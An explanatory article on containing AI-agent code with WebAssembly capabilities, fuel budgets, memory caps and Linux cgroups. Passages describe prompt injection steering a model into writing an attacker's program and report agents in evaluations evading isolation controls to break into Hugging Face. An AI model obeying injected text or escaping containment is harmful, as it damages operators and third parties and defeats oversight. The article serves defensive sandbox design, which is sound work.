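# WebAssembly capabilities and per-instance resource limits as containment for code run by AI agents

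## How agent code runs inside a WebAssembly sandbox

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out. One of the most common actions is writing and running code, often on a machine shared with other users or agents. The machine's operator wants to limit how much processor time, memory, disk space and network traffic the code can use. Code that uses too much of any of these causes a denial of service, in which the machine slows down, fills up or crashes and nobody else can use it. One way to set such limits is WebAssembly (Wasm), a portable binary instruction format whose programs can access only their own memory and the functions that the host environment supplies. Browsers have used it for years to run code from untrusted websites.

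The same properties have attracted agent builders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a basic loop in which the agent writes code, a sandbox runs it and the output goes back to the agent. Wasm can serve as that sandbox. Akamai, a cloud company, sells a service that uses Wasm to sandbox both agents and the code they write. IronClaw, an agent framework that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines, runs the tools its agents call directly in Wasm and gives them access only to a workspace folder.

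### Why agent code uses too much

The simplest cause of runaway resource use is a bug. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wanted limits on CPU and memory so that an endless loop that keeps lengthening a string would not crash his application or the user's computer. *Running in CIRCLE?* (2025), a benchmark for the code interpreters that come with language models, covers exhausted CPU, memory and disk space. A single prompt can cause any of these.

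Another cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page, file or message and the model treats it as a command. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* describes an application that asks a model for Python code to draw a chart, then runs the result on its own server. If injected text has steered the model, the server runs the attacker's program. Filtering the code first helps little, because Python code can reach the same system function in many ways and a filter rarely blocks them all. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, warns that smaller and cheaper models make more mistakes and are more likely to follow injected instructions.

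An agent may also pursue a goal its operator never intended. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Days earlier, the volume of the agents' activity had taken down an internal package service they shared.

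A bug exhausts whatever resource the program uses most, and a cap on that resource stops it. But an attacker, or an agent that keeps working at a task it cannot solve, may try one resource after another until it finds one without a cap.

Human approval of every action would in principle catch all of this, but Willison thinks this is a terrible way to work because people soon approve everything without reading it. Some coding agents use a second model to review risky actions. He finds these reviews appear to work well, though unlike a sandbox, they still depend on a model judging each action correctly.

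### Modules, instances and host calls

Wasm is an instruction set for a virtual processor. A compiler translates a program written in a language such as Rust or C into Wasm instructions. A runtime, the program that loads and executes Wasm code, then typically translates the Wasm instructions into instructions for the physical processor. WASI's *Introduction* lists nine runtimes that work outside or alongside browsers, including Wasmtime and Wasmer.

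The compiler produces a module, a file that contains functions and definitions of memories and variables. To run it, the runtime creates an instance, a running copy of the program with its own memory. W3C's *Introduction* (2026), the opening of the official specification, defines this memory, called linear memory, as a contiguous array of raw bytes that has an initial size and can grow while the program runs. The project's website, WebAssembly (2025), announced version 3.0 of the standard in September 2025. This version lets a module declare several such memories, and the same rules apply to each.

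People who work with Wasm call the running code the guest. The host is everything around it: the runtime, the application that contains the runtime, and the machine they run on. The embedder is the developer or application that configures the runtime and builds it into a product.

The guest is confined largely because its instruction set has no instruction for making a system call or reading an arbitrary address on the machine. Guest code can do arithmetic, branch, call functions, and load and store bytes in linear memory, where a C pointer becomes an offset from the start. According to Wasmtime's *Security* page, every access must stay within bounds, and by default the runtime relies on the processor's page protection to detect one that does not. An out-of-bounds access causes a trap, which immediately aborts execution and which the guest cannot catch. The guest also cannot jump into the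 host's code, because every call and branch must go to a known destination of the right type, and return addresses are stored in memory that the guest cannot access.

A guest can only compute in its own memory unless it calls functions from outside its module. The module lists these functions as imports, each with a name and a type, and the embedder supplies their code when it creates the instance. In a call to one of these functions, known as a host call, the guest passes a few numbers, often the position and length of some bytes in its linear memory, and the host does the work and returns an answer. W3C lets the embedder decide which functions a guest receives.

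The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of functions for files, clocks, randomness and networking, so programs don't have to be written for one host's own functions. WASI controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable grants to use a particular resource. Even if a guest has a function for reading files, it can read only those in folders the host has opened for it.

None of the mechanisms described so far limits how much computation or memory an instance uses. WebAssembly's *Security* page lists out-of-bounds access, division by zero and call stack overflow among the operations that cause a trap. Endless loops are not on the list, since they are valid programs and may never access memory outside their own. The runtime's settings provide the limits on computation and memory: fuel (a budget that falls as Wasm instructions execute), epoch interruption (a deadline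 that the host enforces) and a cap on the growth of linear memory.

### Two ways in

A Rust program written by an agent can be compiled directly to Wasm. The resulting module consists of the agent's own code, and the runtime executes little else.

This is harder with Python. As Willison explains, a Python program can construct and execute new code while it runs, so a full interpreter has to be present. The usual solution is to compile the interpreter to Wasm. The module is then the same for every request, and the agent's script is loaded into linear memory as text for the interpreter to execute. Willison did this with MicroPython, a small Python implementation for microcontrollers, and got a module of 362 kilobytes. Pyodide does the same for CPython, the standard interpreter, but targets browsers and the JavaScript runtime Node.js. NVIDIA sends the model's code to the user's browser, where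 it runs in Pyodide and puts almost no load on the shared server. This works well for charts on a web page, but not for an agent that has to work on files on the server.

An emulator goes further than an interpreter by running an entire operating system inside the sandbox. One of the three prototypes in Willison's post on external sandboxes uses v86, a PC emulator compiled to Wasm, to boot a small Linux system. The agent stays outside and sends in shell commands. The guest system has its own kernel, but the Wasm runtime still relies on the real machine's kernel.

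When a script runs through an interpreter, the runtime meters the interpreter and the script together, without separating the two. Willison set a default budget of 20 million units of fuel for MicroPython and admitted that the units are hard to reason about. In Willison's earlier experiment, in February 2023, a build of CPython used about 231 million units to print one line, so the MicroPython budget would have stopped it before it printed anything.

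Developers are also tempted to keep an interpreter instance alive between requests, because starting one has high overhead and the agent can reuse its earlier variables. In the MicroPython package, a waiting session stays inside a host call until the next piece of code arrives. It executes no Wasm instructions and uses no fuel while it waits, but it still holds a thread and its linear memory. Willison challenged GPT-5.5, a strong model, to break out of this sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote. He still recommends the package only to people willing to take a significant risk. His escape test also did not measure how much a guest can consume while staying inside the sandbox.

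### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an agent needs the average of one column in a CSV file, a table stored as plain text. It writes a ten-line Python script that computes the average and writes it to a second file. The operator's application contains Wasmtime and a copy of CPython compiled to Wasm, a setup similar to Willison's 2023 experiment. The figures below come from that experiment.

1. The application reads the interpreter's module from disk, and the runtime validates it and translates it into machine code. The host spends CPU, memory and disk on this before the guest has executed a single instruction. A cache of the translated code, which Willison switched on, saves most of the work the next time.
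2. The application opens the folder with the CSV file and grants it to a new instance, and the runtime sets aside linear memory. Willison's interpreter occupied 160 pages of 64 KiB each, or 10 MiB. The host keeps its own records of the instance and its open files, and these lie outside linear memory.
3. The interpreter starts up and reads the script. This is guest CPU time, and for a short script it is probably most of what the guest will use: nearly all of the 231 million units for a one-line program must have gone on start-up.
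4. The script opens and reads the CSV file, which the interpreter turns into host calls. The runtime checks that the file lies in the granted folder and passes the request to the operating system's kernel. The kernel fetches the data from disk, usually keeps a copy in its own cache, and the bytes end up in linear memory. The CPU time belongs to the runtime and the kernel, and the memory is partly the host's and partly the guest's.
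5. The interpreter splits the text into numbers, adds them and divides. All of this is guest CPU and linear memory. If the file is large, linear memory has to grow, and the runtime can refuse.
6. The script writes the mean to the second file through further host calls. The kernel accepts the bytes and may put them on the disk only later, possibly after the instance has gone.
7. The application collects the output and discards the instance, which frees its linear memory. The new file stays on the disk. In Willison's setup even printed text went to a temporary file on the host, so a script that only prints uses disk space too.

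Fuel measures the start-up and the arithmetic well because both consist of Wasm instructions. It measures the reading and writing much less well, because the guest executes only a handful of instructions to make a call, while the host's work depends on how much data the call moves. For one small file, the host work that fuel misses is trivial. The rest of the dispute is about whether it stays trivial for a guest that makes a great many calls or a few very large ones.

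### Versions of WASI

How a guest makes these calls depends on the version of WASI. According to WASI's *Releases*, version 0.1 works with plain modules and bases its functions on Unix. It is now considered legacy but is still widely used in production. Version 0.2, released at the end of January 2024, introduced components, which wrap Wasm code and declare in a typed interface what they need and what they offer. Version 0.3.0, released on 11 June 2026, makes asynchronous calls native, so a guest can start a read or a write and carry on while the host completes it. The Bytecode Alliance, the nonprofit behind Wasmtime, explains that under 0.2 each component had to run its own event loop, the code that tracks unfinished operations. Under 0.3 the host runs one loop for all components, which moves some of this tracking from the guest to the host. Wasmtime runs 0.3 components by default from version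 46, but most tools for producing components still target 0.2. Python's developers, however, ran short of time for 0.2 and decided to go straight to 0.3, according to Python's *PEP 816*.

### Three views on where the limits belong

Some developers hold that the runtime's own grants and limits are enough to contain agent code. WASI's *Security* page comes close to this position when it rates WASI sandboxing "stronger than typical OS-level process isolation" because a guest can do only what the host has granted, even if the host process itself can do more. This argument concerns which resources a guest can reach. Limiting how much of them it uses also depends on the runtime's caps working.

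A more cautious approach is to add operating system limits to those of the Wasm runtime, typically through cgroups, a Linux feature that tracks and limits the resources used by a group of processes. Experiments in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* (2025) lend support to this approach, because they exhausted host resources through the interfaces that runtimes provide to guest code.

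Others would give each agent its own kernel, usually in a microVM, a small virtual machine started for one workload. E2B, a commercial cloud service mentioned in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, already runs agents' code in microVMs that boot in under 200 milliseconds. Opponents mostly object to the overhead. NVIDIA considers microVMs demanding in both resources and engineering, and Wang and Zheng (2026) object in *Sandlock* that both microVMs and containers need extra privileges, require upkeep of system images and take time to start.

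If the runtime's limits caught everything a guest causes, the outer layers would add expense and not much else. Whether they do comes down to four questions:

- Does a CPU limit cover the time that the host spends on a guest's calls, or only the guest's own instructions?
- Does a memory limit cover what the host allocates on a guest's behalf, or only linear memory?
- Can an operator charge disk, network and kernel work to the instance that caused it?
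- Do flaws in the runtime undo the limits that the runtime enforces?

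## The view that the runtime's own grants and limits are enough

A guest cannot fill a disk if the host has given it no folder, and it cannot open thousands of connections if it has no function for opening one. On this view, operators need no second set of limits outside the runtime if they grant each guest only what its task requires and cap the two resources every guest uses, processor time and linear memory.

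Monperrus argues for this approach with a prototype coding agent that can execute code only by writing a Rust program, compiling it to Wasm and running it in Wasmtime. The agent has no shell and no Python interpreter. Most coding agents run commands in a shell, which can reach everything its user can, and their developers then add Linux restrictions to limit it. He argues that those restrictions are meant to stop a general-purpose machine from doing harmful things, whereas "we hand over a machine that cannot do them".

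Each run in this prototype gets 20 billion units of fuel by default, and each instruction uses one. Monperrus prefers this to a time limit because a program that finishes in time on an idle machine may fail on a busy one, and because a timeout can stop a program halfway through a write. A program with a fuel budget always stops at the same point. He adds that it leaves nothing half-done, but a program that updates two files can still run out of fuel after the first. He also counts it as an advantage that compiling the program uses none of the budget, but the Rust compiler runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and fuel does not limit it.

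His design also produces a useful record. The agent has to name the folders it wants in the call that starts the program, and that call goes into a log. Anyone can later see from the log which folders a run could have changed, though not how much it wrote. A supervising program can also refuse a folder outside the workspace without analyzing any Rust code.

### How a host grants access

Under WASI's design principles, a guest can access a resource only through a handle, which is WASI's form of a capability. The guest either receives the handle from the host or obtains it using a handle it already has. It cannot access a file just by knowing the file's name. Linux capabilities are different because they apply to a whole process, not to a particular resource.

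In WASI 0.1, the host grants access when it starts the module. Suppose an operator wants a guest to see one folder under the name /work. The runtime opens the folder before any guest code runs and stores it in the instance's table. The guest receives the folder's position in the table, a small number called a file descriptor. To read a file, the guest passes this number and a path to the runtime. The runtime looks up the number, checks that the path stays inside the folder, opens the file and returns a new number for it.

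A guest can pass any number, but the runtime looks it up only in that instance's table, so a lucky guess reaches only something the host has already granted. If the table contains no folder, the guest still has functions for reading and writing files but nothing to use them on. According to WASI, folders are granted in the command that starts the module. The module file therefore doesn't show which folders the module will receive.

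WASI 0.2 made files, networking, environment variables, clocks and randomness separate imports, and the host can supply some and withhold others. The component file lists its imports, so an operator can read the list before running the component and reject it if, say, it imports networking.

This list can overstate what a program needs, because a language's standard library forces every component to import files and sockets, whether or not it uses them. The Bytecode Alliance plans to fix this by adding optional imports. The list is also of little use for judging a Python script, because it describes only the interpreter.

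WASI 0.2 required a guest to pass a network handle to each operation that opened a connection or looked up an address. WASI 0.3 removes the handle, and the host instead grants network access once for the component's whole world, which is its full set of imports and exports. This makes programs simpler to write, and the host still decides whether a component gets network access. But an operator who wants only part of a program online now has to put that part in a separate component.

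### Comparison with an ordinary process

WASI's claim to be stronger than typical process isolation is fair for a program started in the ordinary way on Linux or Windows. Such a program inherits its user's permissions, so it can read any file the user can. This is called ambient authority. The white paper for seL4, a small operating system kernel built around capabilities, describes a user who wants an untrusted program to process one file and access nothing else. It argues that Linux has no clean way to do this, so people resort to containers and other workarounds. With capabilities, the user can give the program access to only the input file and an output file.

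Capabilities also prevent a subtler failure called the confused deputy. Suppose a compiler has extra privileges because it must write to a protected log. A user names the password file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it because the system checks only the compiler's permissions. In a capability system, the user has to give the compiler access to the output file, not just its name, and users can't give access they don't have.

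The comparison is with a "typical" process, however. WASI's documentation acknowledges that an operating system can add further sandboxing to a process, and with enough of it, the process may have as little access as a Wasm guest. WASI's advantage is that the guest starts with no access, so the operator does not have to find and close every opening.

This advantage also depends on the runtime working correctly, since a flaw in its checks could give the guest the permissions of the host process.

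The comparison is weakest for resource consumption. An operating system counts processor time, memory and open files for each process. If an application runs twenty Wasm instances in one process, the kernel counts their use together, so each instance has its own accounting only if the runtime or the embedder provides it.

### Sandboxes that rely on Wasm

Limits on CPU and memory were only one of the six requirements Willison started with for his MicroPython sandbox. He also wanted strict control over file access, network access only through a layer he controls, and a way to let the code call selected functions of his application. The sandbox had to install like any other Python package and be robust, well supported and clearly documented. Wasmtime meets much of this list. It supports memory limits directly, uses fuel to limit CPU use, and has a maintained Python library. Willison has released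 his sandbox as an alpha version, which he admits is ironic because he had complained about immature sandbox projects.

His database tool, Datasette, has a plugin that lets an agent use this sandbox. The plugin's documentation, *Run Python code in a MicroPython/WASM sandbox*, gives the default limits. Each conversation has its own interpreter with up to 16 MiB of linear memory. The plugin keeps at most 16 interpreters, closing the least recently used one to stay within that limit, so their linear memories can add up to 256 MiB. Each execution gets 10 million units of fuel and five seconds. The plugin renews the fuel for every execution, so this limit doesn't cap the total fuel used in a conversation, even if the agent runs hundreds of executions.

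The code in this plugin has no network access and, by default, no access to the host's files. It can, however, call a host function that runs a read-only database query. The query runs with the current user's permissions, which avoids the confused deputy problem. But fuel does not count the database's work, because that work happens outside Wasm, so other limits have to stop a slow query.

*Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolPro, a research system that lets an agent send a whole Rust program to a web service instead of calling the service one step at a time. The server compiles the program to Wasm and runs it in Wasmtime with no network or file access. The program's only import is a function that takes the name of a service operation, its arguments and a label indicating whether the operation changes anything.

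A mediator on the host handles every call to this function. It checks the label and can log the call. If the program crashes and the server runs a repaired version, the mediator returns the saved results of changes that already went through, so the service does not make them twice.

ToolPro reduced the time to complete a task by up to 53.4%. In a breakdown of that time, compilation took a little over five seconds and execution in the sandbox about two and a half. The experiments measured speed, traffic and accuracy, but did not test whether a hostile program could overload the server or the services behind it. A ToolPro program may contain loops, and Liu and colleagues give no maximum number of calls.

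Akamai's service for agents, Agent Sandbox, runs on Akamai Functions, which the company describes as based on Wasmtime. The platform's documentation, *Quotas and limits*, lists far more limits than any of the research prototypes has. Besides CPU time, memory and elapsed time, Akamai limits the number and size of outbound requests a deployed function can make, how often it can read and write stored values, and how much it can log. Customers can ask for some of these limits to be raised. The figures are Akamai's own.

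NVIDIA is also a vendor, and its design does little to support this view of WASI because it relies on the user's browser sandbox to contain the code. NVIDIA gives no numerical limits on what the code may use there.

| Sandbox | CPU | Memory | Elapsed time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monperrus's agent | 20 billion units of fuel per run | No figure given | No figure given | Folders named in each call |
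| Datasette plugin | 10 million units of fuel per execution | 16 MiB per interpreter | 5 seconds | Read-only database queries |
| Liu and colleagues' ToolPro | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given | One mediated function for service calls |
| Akamai Functions, Standard tier | 500 milliseconds | 20 MiB | 15 seconds | Up to 10,000 outbound requests per minute |
| NVIDIA's design | No figure given | No figure given | No figure given | Whatever the browser allows |

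The two fuel budgets differ by a factor of 2,000, although the smaller one has to cover an interpreter as well as the script. Developers evidently don't agree on how much fuel agent code should need. Monperrus and Willison both show an endless loop running out of fuel, which is good evidence that the cap works for pure computation. Neither reports what happens when a guest tries to exhaust the host's resources through the calls it is allowed to make.

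### A grant does not say how much

The main objection to this view is that a WASI capability determines which resource a guest may use but not how much of it. A guest with permission to write to a folder can fill the disk without exceeding that permission. Withholding the folder solves the problem only for guests that can work without one.

Capabilities can also include resource amounts, as they do in KeyKOS, an operating system in production use since 1983. Its original developer, Tymshare, sold time on shared computers to customers who did not trust one another. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues), one of the main requirements was more accurate accounting than any existing system offered. KeyKOS calls capabilities "keys", and Hardy's *KeyKOS Architecture* (1985) gives the basic rule that a program can cause only the actions its keys allow.

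KeyKOS applied this rule to processor time and storage as well:

- To run at all, a process needed a key to a meter, which held a certain amount of processor time. Someone with a meter could divide it into smaller ones for other processes.
- To obtain storage, a program needed a key to a space bank, which held a certain number of 4 KiB pages. A department that had bought a megabyte received a bank with 256 pages, and banks could also create smaller banks.

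The KeyKOS kernel allocated no additional memory for itself while it ran, so, as Bomberger and colleagues point out, it could never run out of space. A program could use up its own space bank, but its requests could not make the kernel's records grow.

seL4 makes memory a grant in a similar way. When the system starts, the first process holds capabilities to all the free memory, apart from a small fixed amount that the kernel keeps. This free memory is called untyped because it has no purpose yet. To create a thread, an address space or another kernel object, a process converts some of its own untyped memory. A process that creates too many objects therefore exhausts its own supply and leaves everyone else's alone.

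Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018), in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, added processor time to seL4's capability system. A thread in their design can run only if it has a capability to a scheduling context, which contains a budget *C* and a period *T*, where *C* ≤ *T*. The thread can run for at most *C* in each period, so its maximum share of a processor core is *C*/*T*. In an example from the seL4 white paper, a network driver gets 3 microseconds in every 10, or 30%, and a vehicle's control program gets 3 milliseconds in every 5, or 60%. The driver can interrupt the control program whenever data arrives, but it cannot take enough time to make the control program miss its deadline. Setting the budget and period requires a separate control capability, according to seL4's *MCS Extensions*, so a process without that capability cannot give itself a larger share.

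KeyKOS meters had no such period. Lyons and colleagues note that a meter entitled a process to an amount of time without guaranteeing when the process would get it. A fuel budget has a similar weakness, because it limits only the total number of instructions a guest executes. The guest can use the whole budget at once while other guests wait.

seL4 also has an answer to work that one program does on behalf of another. When a client calls a server, the server can run on the client's scheduling context, and the kernel then charges its processor time to the client. A host call in Wasm is a similar arrangement, but fuel does not charge the host's work to the guest. seL4's approach has a gap of its own: its developers have proved mathematically that the kernel stops one program from blocking another's authorised use of resources, but these proofs do not yet cover timing.

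No WASI proposal turns amounts of a resource into grants in this way. The proposals WASI has listed in its implementation phase cover input and output, clocks, randomness, files, sockets, command-line programs and HTTP. Each concerns a type of resource or a way to use it.

WASI's developers have discussed the problem on the project's issue tracker, though. In *Should WASI attempt to specify any form of resource limits?*, alexcrichton asks whether WASI should guarantee guests anything about resource consumption. A vulnerability in Wasmtime prompted the question. The runtime had set no limit on how many handles a guest could create, and each handle used none of the guest's resources but added to a table in the host's memory. KeyKOS and seL4 are designed to rule out this kind of growth.

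One suggestion was to add functions modelled on ulimit, the Unix command for limiting a process, so that a guest could look up its limits and raise them as far as the host allowed. Another suggestion was to document the longest list that each WASI function must accept. The ulimit-style functions would come closest to the older systems, but a guest still could not divide its allowance and pass part of it to another component.

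In March 2026, ricochet (2026) proposed a more modest change to the rules for components, which would let a runtime abort any call between components that exceeds a limit on the number of handles or the amount of data transferred. The standard would permit such limits without setting their size. The proposal compares this to the instruction that enlarges linear memory, which a runtime may already refuse. Two runtimes could both follow the standard and stop the same program at different points, so an operator would still have to know the limits of the runtime they use.

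### Counting at the interface

Supporters of the view can reply that the embedder can set amounts, so WASI does not need to specify them. The code behind an import is hidden from the guest, so the embedder can supply a version of the interface that counts what the guest uses and rejects calls that would exceed a limit.

For a folder, this would work as follows:

1. The embedder keeps the real folder and gives the guest a substitute with the same functions.
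2. When the guest writes to a file, the substitute adds the number of bytes to a running total.
3. If the total is still below the limit, the substitute passes the write on to the real folder.
4. If it is not, the substitute returns an error, as a full disk would, and the guest can deal with it or stop.

The seL4 white paper calls the same technique interposition and describes a security monitor that takes the place of a file and carries out only the requests that pass its checks. WASI 0.2 was designed with such substitutes in mind. The Bytecode Alliance reports a demonstration in which one component surrounds another and records every call in or out, so that a developer can replay the calls later. A component in the same position could count calls.

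Every call in ToolPro already passes through a mediator, so its designers would need to add little more than a counter and a limit. Akamai goes further and counts several kinds of use. Its key-value store accepts up to 1,000 reads and 50 writes per second from each function, and after 10 MiB of log messages in one invocation, the platform gives a warning and drops the rest. These limits show that a large provider considers counting at the interface practical, although the documentation gives no measurements of how well they protect other customers.

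A wrapper that counts calls or bytes treats two one-kilobyte transfers alike, even though they may require very different amounts of work from the database or the kernel. Size limits can also have exceptions. According to Akamai's documentation, the limits on request and response size do not apply when a function streams the data through, and only related limits, such as total memory, then restrict it.

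The embedder also has to wrap every interface through which a guest can consume a shared resource. This is easy for ToolPro, which has a single import, and much harder for a full Python interpreter that needs files, clocks and sockets. For now, a wrapper built as a separate component could also noticeably slow down a program that makes many small calls. The Bytecode Alliance cites measurements in which the machinery for asynchronous calls added roughly 3.5 times overhead to ordinary calls between components. Its developers plan to remove most of this overhead.

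The runtime also does some work before a wrapper can refuse it. When a component passes a list or a string to a host function, the runtime copies the data out of the guest's memory before calling the function. alexcrichton reports that Wasmtime once had no limit on the size of these copies. A wrapper on the host would have received an oversized value only after the runtime had allocated memory for it, so this limit has to be in the runtime.

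## The view that the operating system must also set limits

The kernel can measure the work it does for a guest's host calls better than a wrapper can. On this view, the runtime should keep limiting Wasm instructions and linear memory, and the operating system should limit the resources it provides for host calls.

Shillaker and Pietzuch (2020) made an early case for operating system limits in *Faasm*, which describes a system they built to run short cloud functions in Wasm. They argue that Wasm's confinement protects memory but does not divide up the processor or the network. *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers* recommends filling this gap with two Linux features, cgroups and XFS file system quotas. Wasmtime and Wasmer have no settings for cgroups, so an operator has to put a process into a cgroup before starting the runtime in it.

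### What Linux can limit

Linux arranges cgroups in a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation, states that a limit on one cgroup also constrains every cgroup below it, whatever limits those have.

The CPU limit sets a budget and a period, as a seL4 scheduling context does. Unlike fuel, it counts the time the kernel spends on the group's system calls as well as the time spent running the group's programs.

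The memory limit also covers more than a cap on linear memory does. It includes the kernel's cached copies of files, some of the kernel's records about those files, and network buffers. For the agent that averages a column in a CSV file, the limit would cover the interpreter's linear memory, the runtime's records of the instance and normally the cached copy of the file. Heo concedes that this accounting is "not completely water-tight".

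The disk limit in a cgroup restricts speed, but a guest that writes slowly can still fill the disk, so the operator also needs a quota on space. The operator should also limit the number of files, since a file system can run out of room for new files while it still has free space. For the network, Linux traffic shaping limits how fast data can pass through an interface.

| Mechanism | What it counts | What happens at the limit | Can it separate threads of one process? |
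|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cgroup | Processor time per period | The group waits | Yes |
| Memory cgroup | Program memory, file cache, some kernel memory | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process | No |
| Process-number cgroup | Processes and threads | The group cannot start more | Yes |
| Disk cgroup | Bytes and operations per second on each device | The kernel delays requests | No |
| File system quota | Disk space and number of files | The file system refuses the operation | Only if each has its own restricted storage |
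| Traffic shaping | Data per second through an interface | The kernel delays or drops data | Only if each has its own interface |

Quotas work well with WASI. The operator can set up storage with a fixed amount of space and grant the guest access only to a folder there, which limits both where the guest can write and how much.

A separate process also gives the operator a dependable way to stop an agent. Linux can kill every process in a cgroup and in the cgroups below it, including any that start while the kill is in progress. Epoch interruption stops only Wasm code, so it can't take effect until a host call returns, whereas the kernel can usually kill a process in the middle of one. The kernel then frees the process's memory and closes its files. Killing the process doesn't delete what it wrote to disk or take back requests it has already sent.

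Even with all these limits in place, some kernel work never appears in the account of the process that caused it.

### Many instances in one process

By default, all threads of a process belong to the same cgroup. An administrator can spread them over several cgroups to divide processor time or to limit the number of threads, but memory and disk limits still apply to the process as a whole. The command that kills a cgroup doesn't work on a group of threads.

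Suppose an application runs 20 instances in one process with a 4 GiB memory limit, and one instance makes the host allocate more and more memory on its behalf. When the process reaches 4 GiB, the kernel tries to free memory, which can slow down all 20 instances. If it can't free enough, it kills the process. The limit protects the rest of the machine, but the other 19 instances lose their work.

Many Wasm platforms are nevertheless built this way. *Kirin* (Bauer, Werner and Borges, 2026) describes an orchestrator, a program that starts, stops and scales services. It runs every Wasm service on the machine in one process. Each request gets its own instance. Wasmtime caps the instance's memory, and Kirin limits the instance's running time with epoch interruption. The instances run as lightweight tasks that share a pool of threads, so even per-thread CPU limits would not separate one guest from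 another.

Bauer and colleagues chose not to build on existing container tools, which can use adapters called shims to start a Wasm program in place of a container and manage its resources. Shims are the most direct way to put Wasm under the cgroup limits that container platforms already use, but Bauer and colleagues describe them as still in incubation.

Faasm combined Wasm with cgroups without giving each function a process:

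- Each function has its own thread, and a CPU cgroup gives every thread an equal share of processor time. Since the function's host calls run on the same thread, the kernel charges their processor time to it too.
- Each function also has its own virtual network interface, with limits on how fast it can send and receive.
- The runtime caps memory, because cgroups cannot do so for a single thread. A function's request for more memory fails if it would exceed a preset amount.

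The memory cap covers the function's own region but not everything the runtime allocates for it, and Shillaker and Pietzuch describe no limit on disk bandwidth.

The limits Faasm does have add little overhead. A function that did nothing started in 5.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for a Docker container. A machine with 32 GB of memory had room for about 70,000 such functions or 8,000 containers. A comparison with a plain process would have been a better measure of the overhead of process isolation, because Docker does much more than start a process.

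### A cap on each instance does not bound the machine

Suppose a machine has 64 GiB of memory and its operator caps each instance at 256 MiB. If 500 instances are running, they may claim

500 × 256 MiB = 128,000 MiB = 125 GiB,

which is almost twice what the machine has. It can run out of memory without any instance exceeding its cap.

Operators often accept this risk because most programs stay far below their limits. If a typical instance uses 40 MiB, all 500 need less than 20 GiB. But if 211 of them grow to 256 MiB at the same time and the rest stay at 40 MiB, the total exceeds 64 GiB.

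The same arithmetic applies to a single agent that can start instances. With 100 instances it can claim 25 GiB, and if each comes with a new fuel budget, it can use 100 budgets.

One answer is admission control, in which the host checks whether it has room before it starts a new instance. The strictest form reserves the full cap for every instance. If the operator keeps 8 GiB for the kernel and the application, the remaining 56 GiB has room for 224 instances, and the next one has to wait. This is safe as far as linear memory goes, but if those 224 instances use 40 MiB each, more than 47 GiB goes unused.

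The waste can be just as bad for coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured agents working on 144 software tasks in containers. An agent used about 185 MB most of the time, but tool calls such as running tests could push this up to 4 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme task, peak memory use was 15.4 times the average. A machine with 128 GB has room for only 32 to 64 agents if 2 to 4 GB must be reserved for each. With a limit near the average, the kernel could kill agents during their tests, and they would lose everything they had worked out.

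A host can also admit work according to what the machine is actually using. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepSeek's sandbox platform does this, so the limits of its sandboxes can add up to more than the machine has. This works until many agents become busy at once.

TideSand, their own system, therefore checks again before each demanding tool call:

1. A proxy sits between the agent and the language model and looks for commands in the model's response.
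2. If the response contains a command that may need a lot of processor time, the proxy holds it back until the machine has room. To the agent, this looks like a slow model.
3. To estimate how much room the command needs, TideSand takes the highest CPU use in the sandbox's last three demanding calls. If this is at least half the sandbox's limit, it reserves the whole limit. Otherwise it reserves the estimate, or the sandbox's background use if that is higher.

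With a limit of eight cores, a sandbox that recently peaked at three would normally get a reservation of three, and one that peaked at four would get all eight. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as strict reservation while keeping the running times of commands accurate. It uses containers, but Li and colleagues designed it to work with any other kind of sandbox that supports the same operations, including saving and restoring a sandbox's state.

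TideSand's predictions suit ordinary agents better than hostile ones. A guest could use few resources for three calls and then use as much as it can. Its own limit would still apply, and TideSand can shut down sandboxes when the machine is full and rerun their commands later. But an operator who expects attacks should choose limits that keep the machine running even when the predictions are wrong.

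Admission control limits how much work the machine accepts, and a budget for each agent keeps one agent from using all of the machine's capacity. Nested cgroups are well suited to enforcing these budgets. For example, each agent could have a cgroup with a 2 GiB limit, and each of its instances could run in its own process, in a nested cgroup with a 256 MiB limit. The agent may start 20 instances, whose limits add up to 5 GiB, but the kernel intervenes when their combined use reaches 2 GiB, and it kills only processes in that agent's cgroup. If the host admits no more than 28 agents, their budgets add up to at most 56 GiB.

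AgentCgroup uses a similar tree, with a cgroup for each tool call, so that a test run can have more memory than a command that lists files. Agents can also declare what they expect to need. An agent manipulated by injected text could ask for far too much, so the limit on the agent as a whole must apply regardless of what it declares. In a preliminary test with several agents competing for memory, the system reduced the 95th-percentile delay for high-priority work by 29%.

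A CPU cgroup limits how fast an agent uses processor time but not the total, so an agent stuck on an impossible task can use its share all day. The kernel reports each cgroup's total, as Heo notes, so the operator can stop an agent when that total reaches a fixed amount.

### The cost in speed and density

The main objection is that operators often choose Wasm because thousands of instances fit into one process. Cloudflare's *Security model* makes this objection most forcefully. Cloudflare runs its customers' JavaScript and Wasm in V8, Chrome's engine, and separates customers in compartments called isolates. It needs to host thousands of active customers on each machine, so each can use only a couple of megabytes of memory, and a single processor core may switch between thousands of them every second. Cloudflare estimates that giving each customer a separate process could easily multiply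 CPU use by ten and would drastically reduce the number of customers it could serve.

Measurements on Cloudflare's software support the objection for small guests. *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) reports that moving guests into separate processes increased memory use two to five times and CPU time eight times when each guest did very little work. For one unusually demanding guest, memory use rose by 20% to 70% and CPU time by about 60%. The prototype was not optimised, so a production system could probably do better, though it would still have to switch between processes and copy data between them.

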